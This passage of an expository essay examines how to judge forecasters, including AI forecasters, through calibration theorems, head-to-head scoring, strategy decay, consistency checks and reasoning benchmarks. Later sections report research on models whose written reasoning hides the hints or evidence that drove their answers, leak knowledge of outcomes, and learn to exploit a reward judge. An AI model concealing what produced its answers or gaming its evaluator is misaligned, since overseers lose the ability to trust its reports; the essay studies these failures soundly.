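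Few funds had enough skill to cover their costs. When Fama and French added the costs back to returns, they found signs of real skill among the very best funds and of a real lack of skill among the very worst. So a few managers probably could pick shares, but hardly any of the benefit reached their investors. Someone who buys forecasts for trading faces the same problem if the forecasts cost more than they earn.

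In *Mutual Fund Incubation* (2010), Richard Evans describes a practice closer to the swindler's letters. Fund companies often start several small funds privately, see how they perform, then open some of them to the public. Evans found that the privately tested funds beat other funds by about 3.5% after adjusting for risk, but the advantage disappeared once the public could invest. A forecasting company could do the same with ten accounts of $10,000 each and show customers only the one that did well.

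Trading strategies also tend to perform worse after they are published. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) rebuilt 72 strategies for trading American shares. Among those whose original results they could roughly reproduce, the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. They cite an earlier study by McLean and Pontiff that found a drop of 58%.

A strategy can decay because it was never as good as it looked, or because other investors copy it and use up the profit. Falck and colleagues tried to find out which mattered more. Newer strategies lost more, and year of publication alone explained 30% of the differences in decay, but either cause could produce this pattern. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%, while measures of how easily other investors could exploit a strategy added almost nothing.

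The warning signs also help in judging an AI trader. Strategies lost more if they took many steps to calculate or if their past success depended on a few observations. The researchers tested for this dependence by removing a random tenth of the shares, or the 0.1% of observations that mattered most, and recalculating the Sharpe ratio. The statistical strength of the original result only weakly predicted how well it would last.

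### Testing language models that trade shares

Many published results for language-model traders would be hard to judge even with these checks. Fu (2025), in *The New Quant*, reviewed more than fifty studies of language models in finance and found that researchers were inconsistent about preventing leakage and about reporting trading costs and capacity. Capacity is the amount of money a strategy can handle before its own trades worsen the prices it gets. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a strategy that works with $1,000 would work with $1 million.

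In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Li and colleagues tested such strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares. Earlier studies had mostly used short periods and few shares, which made cherry-picking easy. In the broader test, the advantages reported earlier shrank considerably. The models traded too cautiously when the market rose, so they earned less than someone who simply held the shares, and they took too much risk when it fell, so they lost heavily.

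Leakage makes these results more damaging, because a model tested on the past twenty years may remember how some of those years turned out, which should have helped it. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how the best systems of late 2026 would do. But in Gençay's more recent searches, none of the selected strategies had a Sharpe ratio clearly above zero on later data, which is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

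## What a track record can establish in principle

More data would settle many of the doubts about short contests and single trading accounts. Statisticians and economists have also studied what would stay in doubt with unlimited data and no leaks. They ask whether a tester who sees only a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes could tell someone who knows the true odds from someone who knows nothing. She mostly can't when she tests a single forecaster who knows how the test works, but she can when she compares two forecasters and one of them knows the odds.

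### How an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated

Many people judge forecasters by their calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives 30% happen about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability she uses. To measure this, the tester groups the forecasts by probability, squares the gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened, and averages the squared gaps, weighting them by group size. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero.

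The Brier score is this calibration score plus a second part that depends on how mixed the outcomes are within each group. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

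The second forecaster has to know that it rains on half of all days. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that, as long as she picks some of her forecasts at random. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who has seen all her earlier forecasts.

A forecaster who doesn't randomize can fail badly. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and can work out her next forecast. He can make it rain whenever she is going to say less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so each forecast she uses will be at least 50 percentage points away from how often it rained on the days she gave it. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives an example of how randomness helps. If she tosses a coin to decide between 30% and 60%, and the opponent has to choose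 the weather before the toss, he can't be sure of making her wrong.

The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature. Suppose Nature must first announce its method, including any dice it will roll. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest tenth, and over many days the frequencies will settle close to her forecasts. By the minimax theorem, if a game is finite, one side's gain is the other's loss, and both sides may randomise, then neither has an advantage from moving second. So the forecaster can guarantee the same result without hearing Nature's method, by choosing at random among suitable forecasting methods.

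Fooling a tester this way takes a lot of data. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a later survey, gives a version of the proof that needs far more than 1,000 days if the forecasts are rounded to tenths. A forecaster is unlikely to manage it on 200 questions, but can pass simpler tests with easier tricks.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a test that only compares the average forecast with the share of events that happened. An ignorant forecaster can pass it by adding up her forecasts so far and subtracting the number of events that happened. She then says 100% if the difference is negative, 0% if it is positive, and 50% if it is zero. This difference is never more than half an event from zero, so after 200 questions her average forecast is within 0.25 percentage points of the share of events that happened. After the first question,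 she always predicts with certainty that the last outcome will happen again. On coin tosses her Brier score would be about 0.5, twice as bad as that of someone who always says 50%.

### Harder tests of a single forecaster

A tester can look for patterns that a simple calibration test can miss. Suppose the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet days. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, even if the tester checks odd and even days separately. The tester would catch him by checking only the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. But Foster and Vohra report that a forecaster who randomises can satisfy any countable list of such checks at once, including every check that a computer could carry out.

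Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a much more general result, which applies to any test that ends after a fixed number of questions. If such a test has, say, at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who states the true odds, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes are. If the tester chooses among several tests at random, the ignorant forecaster needs to know the chance of each.

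A test with a single question makes the reason fairly clear. If the forecaster says 70% and the event doesn't happen, the tester can't fail her for that, because someone who knew the chance was 70% would fail 30% of the time. With more questions the tester can fail some forecasters, but the argument from the game still works. If Nature announced its method, the forecaster could pass by stating the true odds, so she can also pass without the announcement by randomising her forecasts. Nature can't prevent this by drawing the odds from a lottery, because a lottery over odds amounts to a single set of odds for someone who can't see the draw.

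Sandroni's tester has to stop at a fixed point. Olszewski and Sandroni let her wait as long as she likes, and show that she still can't have a test with all three of these properties:

- it rarely rejects the true odds;
- it uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made;
- an ignorant forecaster can't pass it.

She can have any two of the three. For example, a test that rejects everybody has the last two. To get the first and third, she has to ask at the start for a complete theory, with a forecast for every possible course of events. Her test also has to use forecasts about situations that haven't arisen. A human expert can hardly write all that down. An AI forecaster comes closer to providing it, because a tester with access to the program can run it on invented news, though never on every possible history. Shmaya (2008) later extended the impossibility to practically any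 test that uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes.

A company's willingness to risk a penalty doesn't prove that it knows the odds either. Suppose a forecasting company receives a fee but must pay a penalty if its forecasts ever fail an agreed test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if a company that knew the odds would accept this contract, a company that knew nothing would accept it too, even if the ignorant company judged the contract by the worst possible sequence of outcomes.

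These theorems don't show that charlatans are common or that passing a test without knowledge is easy. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if she could factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Stewart shows that testing generally works if the tester has prior beliefs about the odds and accepts a small chance, judged by those beliefs, of failing a true expert. Real testers have such beliefs, so they are in a better position than the theorems suggest.

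The theorems are still a good reason not to rely on a pass mark, even one based on a proper scoring rule. To set a sensible pass mark for a Brier score, the tester would need to know how uncertain the events were, which is roughly what she wanted the forecaster to tell her. Calibration alone is even less informative, since a developer can improve it with a statistical correction, as Bridgewater did, without learning anything new about any event.

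### Comparing two forecasters

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that adding a second forecaster can change the result. In its simplest form, the paper's test multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened and prefers the forecaster with the higher product. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) summarises the result: if one forecaster knows the true odds and the other is uninformed, either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the two made close forecasts. The number of questions needed for a given reliability is fixed in advance.

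Suppose a hidden coin toss sets each day's chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. One forecaster sees the toss and says 90% or 10% accordingly. Another can't see it and always says 50%. This second forecaster is calibrated, and no test of him alone can fairly fail him, because 50% is the chance of rain for anyone who hasn't seen the toss.

The two forecasters are easy to tell apart when compared side by side. On a day when the likelier weather arrives, the ratio of the informed forecaster's product to his grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. On other days, it shrinks to a fifth of its previous value. In 20 days she should get about 18 good days and two bad ones, which would make her product 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2², or nearly 1,600, times his. The impossibility no longer holds because her forecasts reveal the result of Nature's lottery.

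The ignorant forecaster could still get ahead by luck, but a large lead is unlikely. If her odds are right, his product divided by hers behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds. By Ville's inequality, the chance that his product ever reaches 20 times hers is at most 5%.

If he had said 88% and 12% instead, the evidence after 200 days would typically favor her by only 1.5 to one. The tester couldn't tell which of them knew the odds, but this would hardly matter, because his expected Brier score would be only 0.0004 worse than hers.

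Metaculus's head-to-head score in FutureEval expresses this comparison on a logarithmic scale. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by an average of 20 points on 93 questions, which is a ratio of about 120 million to one. In spring 2026, they led by an average of 1.25 points on 99 questions, a ratio of only 3.4 to one.

Comparing forecasters can't show that the winner is good. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine a fair coin deciding whether it rains, with one forecaster always saying 60% and the other 10%. If five of the first ten days are wet, that record is about 135 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's, though both are wrong. Comparison may also not help a tester who wants to pick a forecaster only if that forecaster knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra cite a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that several ignorant forecasters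 can independently pass a test of that kind.

The opponent's method also has to stay secret. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster who knows both her rival's method and the measure of success knows the whole test, so the earlier impossibility results apply again. Metaculus is therefore right to hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. ForecastBench, by contrast, shows entrants the market price, which they can easily copy.

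The best test of an AI forecaster compares its proper score with that of a strong opponent on the same questions, without letting it see the opponent's forecasts. With enough questions, a tester can add a check that Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed. For example, she can collect the questions to which the bot gave a probability of 50% and the professionals gave 90%. If about 90% of those events happen, the professionals knew something that the bot missed, even if the bot is well calibrated overall. With only 99 shared questions, most groups defined by a pair of forecasts like this would be too small to use.

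### Selection with a guarantee

A developer with many strategies can also use comparison to combine them, and here selection has a surprisingly strong guarantee. She doesn't need to know whether any strategy is lucky or skilled. She gives all of them equal weight at first, and after each outcome she multiplies each strategy's weight by

e^(−2 × its squared gap),

then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

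Suppose two equally weighted strategies give an event probabilities of 80% and 40%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36. Their weights become 65% and 35%, so the first strategy has more influence on the next forecast, but the second still contributes.

The combined forecast p is close to the weighted average, though not quite equal to it. For each possible outcome, the developer calculates

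m = −½ ln(sum of weight × e^(−2 × squared gap)),

and then sets p = ½ × (1 + m for no − m for yes). In the example p is 58.5% on the first question, compared with a plain average of 60%. If the two strategies give the same probabilities on the next question, the combined forecast rises to 64.5%.

The mathematician Vladimir Vovk developed this kind of method in the 1990s. For N strategies, it guarantees that

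combined total of squared gaps ≤ best strategy's total + ½ ln N.

The bound can be proved by tracking the weights without rescaling them, so that they add up to 1 at the start and shrink as the strategies make errors. On each question, the formula gives a forecast whose squared gap is at most half the fall in the logarithm of the total weight, whichever way the event turns out. This is a special property of squared error. Summed over all the questions, the combined forecast's total is therefore at most −½ times the logarithm of the final total weight. That weight is at least the final weight of the best strategy alone, which is (1/N) × e^(−2 × its total), and substituting this value gives the bound.

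With 100 strategies, the combination's total Brier score exceeds the best strategy's by at most ½ ln 100, or about 2.3. Over 200 questions, that is at most 0.0115 per question, so if the best strategy has a Brier score of 0.180, the combination scores 0.1915 or better. With a million strategies, the excess is still at most 0.035 per question. The bound makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so it holds even if the questions are linked or an opponent chooses the answers.

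This protection depends on reweighting gradually, and a developer who always switches to the current leader doesn't have it. Suppose one strategy always says 100% and the other always says 0%, and the developer starts with the first and returns to it whenever the two are tied. If the answers alternate between no and yes, starting with no, the developer's choice is wrong every time. The developer scores 1, while each strategy scores 0.5 and the weighted combination scores about 0.47.

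The best strategy's score in the bound includes its luck. In the earlier example of 100 equally good variants with a true score of 0.180, the luckiest was expected to score 0.153, so the combination should average about 0.165 or better. The combination can beat every variant's true score because variants with independent luck must often disagree, and combining forecasts that disagree cancels some of their errors. If the variants are near copies, the luckiest has a smaller advantage and the combination gains less.

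The guarantee holds even if every strategy is bad. If the best of 100 scores 0.27, the combination may score 0.28, worse than always saying 50%. A developer can keep the combined score below about 0.262 by adding "always say 50%" as another strategy, and can add the market price in the same way.

The method also requires answers to arrive while forecasts are still being made. If all 200 questions are open at once, the developer makes every forecast with equal weights and learns which strategies were good only when it is too late to use them. Most forecasting questions take months to resolve, and for these the bound is much weaker than the one the formula gives.

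She can also start with unequal weights. Suppose she has 99 rewordings of one prompt and one version with a new search tool that she trusts. If she gives the tool half the weight, her total excess over it is at most ½ ln 2, or 0.35. Her excess over the best rewording is at most 2.6, compared with 2.3 under equal weights. She can therefore act on her hunch about the tool at very little risk, which she couldn't do by exempting its score from a correction for luck.

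### Predicting a fact and fitting it afterwards

A developer who combines strategies this way has to commit to each forecast before the answer is known. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether that order matters. A theory predicts a fact if nobody used the fact to build the theory, and accommodates it if somebody did. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Peirce and Popper among those who held similar views. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the order made no difference.

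Maher defends predictivism with an example about coin tosses. One person correctly predicts 99 tosses in advance and then predicts the hundredth. Another watches 99 tosses, writes down a theory that fits them, and also predicts the hundredth. Both have the same evidence about the coin, yet nearly everyone would trust the first person more, because she seems to have a reliable method.

The swindler's last victim also received only correct predictions made in advance, so Maher's example works only if selection is unlikely. Selection isn't a serious possibility there, because the swindler would need about 6 × 10²⁹ recipients to leave one person with 99 correct predictions.

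Scientists behave as if it matters whether a prediction came before the data. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already gathered. Most people think she is overstating the support for her theory, which makes sense only if fitting a theory to known data supports it less than predicting the data would.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, an explanation that suits forecasting well. Their example has two scientists. Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. If we know nothing else about them, Penny's success is a sign that she didn't overfit, and we have no such sign for Annie.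 But if we can see that Annie used a method that penalises complicated theories, her disadvantage may vanish, and she may even do better because she learned from more data.

The Akaike criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcomes and subtracts one for each number fitted to the data. If a correction with one fitted number raises that logarithm by 6, its estimated benefit on new data is 5, so it is probably worth keeping. A scaffold with 40 fitted numbers that raises the logarithm by 30 has an estimated benefit of −10. The criterion doesn't count discarded prompts, so a developer who chose among many versions still needs to correct for the number tried.

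On this view, outsiders can give a backtest full credit even if the developer tuned the system on it, as long as they can see everything she tried and how she guarded against overfitting. They usually can't, and then a successful prediction is valuable because they can trust it without knowing how she built the system.

*Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that whether a theory came before or after the evidence has no scientific importance of its own. If that is right, a thousand questions that were resolved last year are as good a test as a thousand new ones, provided neither the developer nor the model has used the answers. In practice a live test is still better, because it is much easier to show that nobody has used an answer if it doesn't exist yet.

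### Can selection explain success?

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Bas van Fraassen replied in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that selection is enough to explain this success. We can explain why mice run from cats without supposing they understand that cats are their enemies, because mice that didn't run have died out. In the same way, scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the ones they still use succeed.

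Someone could argue that developers have thrown away the AI forecasters that scored badly, so the ones we hear about would have good records whether or not they understand the world.

The usual reply, from Peter Lipton among others, is that selection explains why the surviving theories as a group fit the past, but not why any one of them does. If a club admits only people with red hair, the rule explains why it has no blond members, but we would have to look at a particular member's genes to explain why he has red hair. Likewise, a developer's selection explains why her published system scored well on last year's questions, but to explain why that system gave the right answers, we have to look at how it uses the evidence.

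The reply has more force when applied to future results. Selection on past results guarantees only that the survivors fitted the past. A theory may have survived because it latched on to an actual regularity in nature, as van Fraassen says surviving theories have, and it will then keep working while the regularity lasts. But a theory could also have survived by luck, and we can't tell which happened from survival alone.

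Van Fraassen's defenders can fairly answer that he set out to explain why science as a whole succeeds, not to vouch for each theory. Selection can also produce lasting success, as when a research tournament identified human superforecasters. Selection worked there because people differed in skill and the organisers had enough questions to detect the difference.

How strongly a success suggests that a strategy is good depends on what share of the candidate strategies are good. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, mentions an objection by P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender that nobody knows what share of the theories scientists propose are true. Suppose a good strategy passes a test 80% of the time and a useless one passes 5% of the time. If one strategy in 100 is good, a strategy that passes has only a 14% chance of being good. If one in four is good, the same result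 gives an 84% chance.

A developer who has kept the score of every version of an AI forecaster can use shrinkage, which pulls the top score toward the average, to estimate how the best-scoring version will do on more questions of the same kind. Historians of science have a harder time correcting for selection because nobody can list every theory that a scientist considered.

That estimate doesn't help much with other kinds of questions. The mice that survived were the ones that ran from the cats around them, and running may be useless against a new danger. Similarly, a system selected for doing well on three-month questions has not been selected for doing well on fourteen-year ones, such as the question about colds in 2040.

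## Testing the reasoning itself

Nobody can score a forecast about colds in 2040 for another fourteen years, but a tester can examine the reasoning behind it now. She can read the evidence the forecaster cites, follow its stated steps, and vary the question or the evidence to see how the probability changes. She can't directly observe whether the stated steps produced the probability. These tests are also useful when a forecaster has a long record, because a good record may come from a shortcut.

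### Comparing the reasoning with what happened

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that scores a forecast's outcome, evidence and reasoning separately. It has 345 past questions and 14,141 news articles. An agent works from a simulated date, usually halfway between when the question opened and when its answer became known, and can search only articles from before that date. It gives an answer with a probability and lists its sources. In some settings it also draws a causal graph, a diagram of dated events with arrows showing which led to which.

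Once the outcome is known, a second system collects articles about what led to it and builds its own graph. The evidence score is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in this hindsight collection. The reasoning score is the share of the five most important hindsight events that also appear in the agent's graph. An event counts as a match if the wording is similar and the dates are within a week of each other.

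Chi and colleagues tested six models on a sample of 120 questions. For each model, they dropped the questions that had opened before its training cutoff, which left 525 model-question pairs.

| Setting | Correct answers | Sources in hindsight collection | Key events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 58.7% | – | – |
| Causal graph, no search | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
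| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| The same, one day before the answer | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Live web | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Search raised accuracy by ten percentage points. Adding a causal graph to search lowered accuracy by four points, or 23 answers out of 525. That drop could be noise because the models all answered questions from the same set of 120.

The researchers conclude that drawing causal graphs improves the recovery of key events. Their scores don't quite support this, because an agent that draws no graph gets no score for events. The rise from 4.9% to 9.8% came from giving search to agents that already drew graphs. Even 9.8% is only about half an event per question, though the test is strict. Some key events probably happened after the forecast date, so the agent would have had to predict them to within a week.

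If good reasoning leads to correct answers, correct forecasts should have better evidence behind them. This was true overall for agents with search and graphs, where 62.6% of the sources behind correct forecasts were in the hindsight collection, compared with 48.0% for incorrect ones. Correct forecasts also included slightly more of the key events, 10.8% against 8.0%. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash with search and graphs, the incorrect forecasts had the better sources. Among agents with search alone, the gap in sources was only two points.

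Hindsight could produce such a gap even if the reasoning behind correct and incorrect forecasts were equally good. Suppose a union threatens to strike. One forecaster cites progress in the talks and predicts no strike, while another cites the union's threats and predicts one. If the talks succeed, a system looking for explanations of the outcome will collect articles about the talks, so the first forecaster will score better on both evidence and outcome. If the talks had broken down at the last minute, the same arguments would have received the opposite scores.

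The hindsight graphs also contain mistakes. Human reviewers checked 492 events and accepted 68%. They rejected 23% because the event had the wrong date, its source didn't support it, or they couldn't confirm that it had happened. They didn't check every causal link. The benchmark therefore tests reasonably well whether an agent finds relevant sources, but it's a weak test of how well the agent reasons from them.

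### Separating research from judgment

A forecaster can fail by not finding the important facts or by misjudging them. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes using the second version of Bench to the Future, which has 1,417 questions from late 2025 and a frozen copy of the web. They first let each agent do its own research, then gave every model the same research summaries and no search tool.

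Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.131, when it did its own research, but its score worsened to 0.153 with the shared summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143 with its own research and 0.141 with the summaries. Opus's lead therefore seems to have come from finding better evidence, since Gemini did better when both had the same material. The comparison doesn't fully separate research from judgment, because a forecaster also uses judgment when it decides what to search for next.

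Liptay and colleagues then asked expert human forecasters to read the reasoning behind 130 of Opus's forecasts. These were its least accurate 5% and the 5% that did worst compared with a stronger forecaster the team had built. The experts found significant reasoning errors in only 24 and judged most of the 130 forecasts to be high quality.

A bad score is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that agents did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of their questions, with or without search. Even a perfect forecaster would do worse than that constant forecast on a quarter of questions if every event had a true chance of 75%.

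One error the experts found was in Opus's forecast of whether Nigeria's university lecturers would start a new national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. No new strike took place, but Opus had put the chance at 72%, largely because the union's president had promised that the next strike would be "total". At the same press conference, he had said that the union would meet to decide what to do next. Opus noted this during its research but left it out of its final analysis. The stronger forecaster put the chance at 30%, citing progress in the talks and the union's habit of giving the government several weeks' grace.

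The other published case was a Brazilian recycling bill whose vote was repeatedly delayed. Opus gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. It ran 17 searches about the bill's progress but didn't take into account that Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. In a second run, Opus came across the summit, but its forecast was still only 35%. The stronger forecaster gave 70%, and the bill passed twelve days before the summit. Incomplete research alone therefore can't explain the error. A tester could have discovered this before the vote by giving Opus the information about the summit and running the forecast again.

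The team also found that 38% of the stronger forecaster's explanations prominently discussed how the forecast might be wrong, compared with 10% of Opus's. Better forecasters may tend to do this, but the difference may instead come from the structured format for explanations that the team gave the stronger system and not Opus. The researchers warn that they may have overfitted the stronger system to these questions. Their review left out forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons, which readers most need to know about when judging a good record.

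### Asking related questions

A tester can check whether a forecaster contradicts itself before any outcomes are known. Suppose it gives a bill a 50% chance of passing and, in a separate session, a 60% chance of not passing. Someone who accepted both numbers as fair prices would pay 50 cents for a contract worth $1 if the bill passes and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. She would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not the bill passed, for a loss of 10 cents.

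Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure. If p is the probability of the event and q the probability of its opposite, then

inconsistency = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q)).

For answers of 50% and 60%, the inconsistency is −2 × ln(0.447 + 0.548), or about 0.01, which the researchers count as a failed check. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but their inconsistency is 0.057. They imply that the chance of the event not happening is both 11% and 1%, which is a more serious disagreement than 50% and 60%.

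The researchers used ten checks. One of the most useful tests whether conditional probabilities are consistent. If a forecaster gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of raising taxes if it wins, the forecaster should give a 30% chance of both. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this check 41% of the time on questions from forecasting websites and 66% of the time on questions from news articles.

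Inconsistent forecasters also tended to have worse Brier scores. With all ten checks combined, the correlations between inconsistency and Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. For individual checks, there were 40 correlations, because each check had two measures of inconsistency and two sets of questions. These ranged from −0.36 to 0.92, with the highest for the conditional check. The forecasters used only eight language models. General ability presumably explains some of the relationship, since the same models' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge had correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 with their Brier scores.

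Forecasts can be consistent even if they use no information about the events. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, including the one for opposites. It fails the conditional check because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%, which may partly explain why that check is a better guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also built a system that adjusted contradictory forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjustment improved consistency on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

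#### Newer results

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. A model that does so may still give contradictory forecasts when it answers each question separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with search by asking it related questions separately. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

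When two forecasts contradict each other, it is hard to know which to change. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. A win by at least five points can't be more likely than a win by at least one, and moving both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

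Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to settle such conflicts by reading the reasoning behind each forecast. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. With only the questions and probabilities, the improvement was 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%. The reasoning evidently contained useful information that the probabilities didn't. But it included facts from separate searches, so the gain may come more from extra evidence than from sound reasoning. The search tool also relied on date limits, which can let later information through.

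A forecaster can obey the laws of probability and still have absurd beliefs. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that puts an 8% chance on Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance on it invading Austria. These numbers imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is an 87.5% chance that Austria is among the victims. FutureSearch had a language model look for and repair such oddities in nine agents' forecasts, then measured how far the repairs moved the average forecast.

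More consistent agents tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across all nine. The repair needed ranged from about one percentage point per question for the most consistent agent, which was also the most accurate, to about two for the least consistent, which was the least accurate. The repairs improved every agent's Brier score by at most 0.0031, and four of the improvements were significant.

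This is encouraging for questions like the one about 2040, because the measure doesn't require known outcomes. However, FutureSearch sells forecasts, and several of the nine agents are versions of the same model. The measure may also partly reflect how closely an agent agrees with the reviewing model. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that agree with it will tend to be accurate, whether or not each agent's own forecasts are consistent. FutureSearch could check this by repeating the test with a much weaker reviewer.

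### Did the explanation produce the forecast?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the forecast. A language model can write a good argument for a probability that it reached in some other way. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that earlier research found unfaithful reasoning to be common across tasks and models, and adds that a model's initial beliefs can affect which reasons it writes down.

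*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting models made by the company Eternis. These models get a question and news articles, write out their reasoning and then answer. When the researchers removed an article that strongly affected the forecast, the written reasoning stayed the same in 23% of cases. The correlation between how much a removal changed the forecast and how much it changed the reasoning was only 0.22. Someone who read only the explanation would often have missed which article mattered.

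The models' reasoning was more transparent about evidence that the researchers had made up. When a false article influenced a forecast, the reasoning omitted this only 2.9% of the time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had found much less transparency. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The difference may be that a news article, unlike a leaked answer, is an acceptable reason for a forecast.

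Sarfati and colleagues also made a model answer before writing any reasoning. Its answer and confidence were mostly the same as afterwards, and writing out the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. The model could still have used the evidence, because it had already read the articles and could have weighed them before writing anything. The result also comes from fairly small models that were given all their evidence at the start. An agent that searches in several rounds can't settle on a forecast based on articles it hasn't found yet.

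A forecast can also rely on leaked knowledge of the outcome even when its reasoning looks sound. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether models can forecast past events as if they didn't know the outcome. Models trained for long reasoning produced the cleanest explanations, with the fewest signs of later knowledge, but their forecasts were the furthest from those of models that really didn't know. A reader can't check a forecast's reasoning step by step, as in mathematics, because there is no single correct argument to compare it with.

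For a user, it matters more that a forecast responds properly to evidence than that its explanation describes how the forecast was produced. A forecaster uses evidence sensibly if it lowers its probability when a drug trial fails, raises it when the trial succeeds, and ignores the colour of the pill, even if its explanation was written afterwards. A developer can also make some steps of the explanation faithful by design, as Cao and colleagues did by calculating the probability from stated factors. The model could still have chosen those factors to produce a number it had already reached.

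### Rewarding good steps instead of good outcomes

If developers reward a forecaster only for correct predictions, they cannot train it directly on questions about 2040. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought proposed building systems from steps that people can understand, and having people check those steps instead of the final results. They gave long-range forecasting as an example of a task whose outcomes come too late to use.

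For the colds question, one step might estimate the chance that a preventive spray works, another the chance that regulators approve it, and another the share of people who would use it every day. Reviewers would compare each estimate with the evidence, and training would favour the kinds of steps they approved. Stuhlmüller and Byun also thought training this way would be safer. Training only on outcomes rewards a powerful system for finding any method that raises its score, including ones its developers would reject if they understood them.

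Research on mathematics partly supports them. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that rewarding correct final answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding correct steps, but more of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to score individual steps and another to score whole solutions. When the models were used to choose among many attempts at a hard problem, the one that scored steps chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other.

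Other developers have had less success. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on final answers, and its 2025 report on the model lists rewards for individual steps among the methods that hadn't worked well. The company found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the judge. All three problems are worse in forecasting. Two experts can reasonably disagree about whether a spray has a 20% or a 40% chance of working, and no proof will settle the disagreement. Requiring steps that people approve of may also rule out methods that are better than ours but harder to follow.

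Developers can combine the two approaches because the outcomes of some steps will be known early. A trial of the spray might report in 2028, and regulators might decide in 2031. A forecaster with a good record on these questions deserves more trust on the colds question, provided its explanation also combines the steps correctly. Humans would still have to judge the long-term steps, such as whether people will keep using the spray.

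### Explanations that win because they sound good

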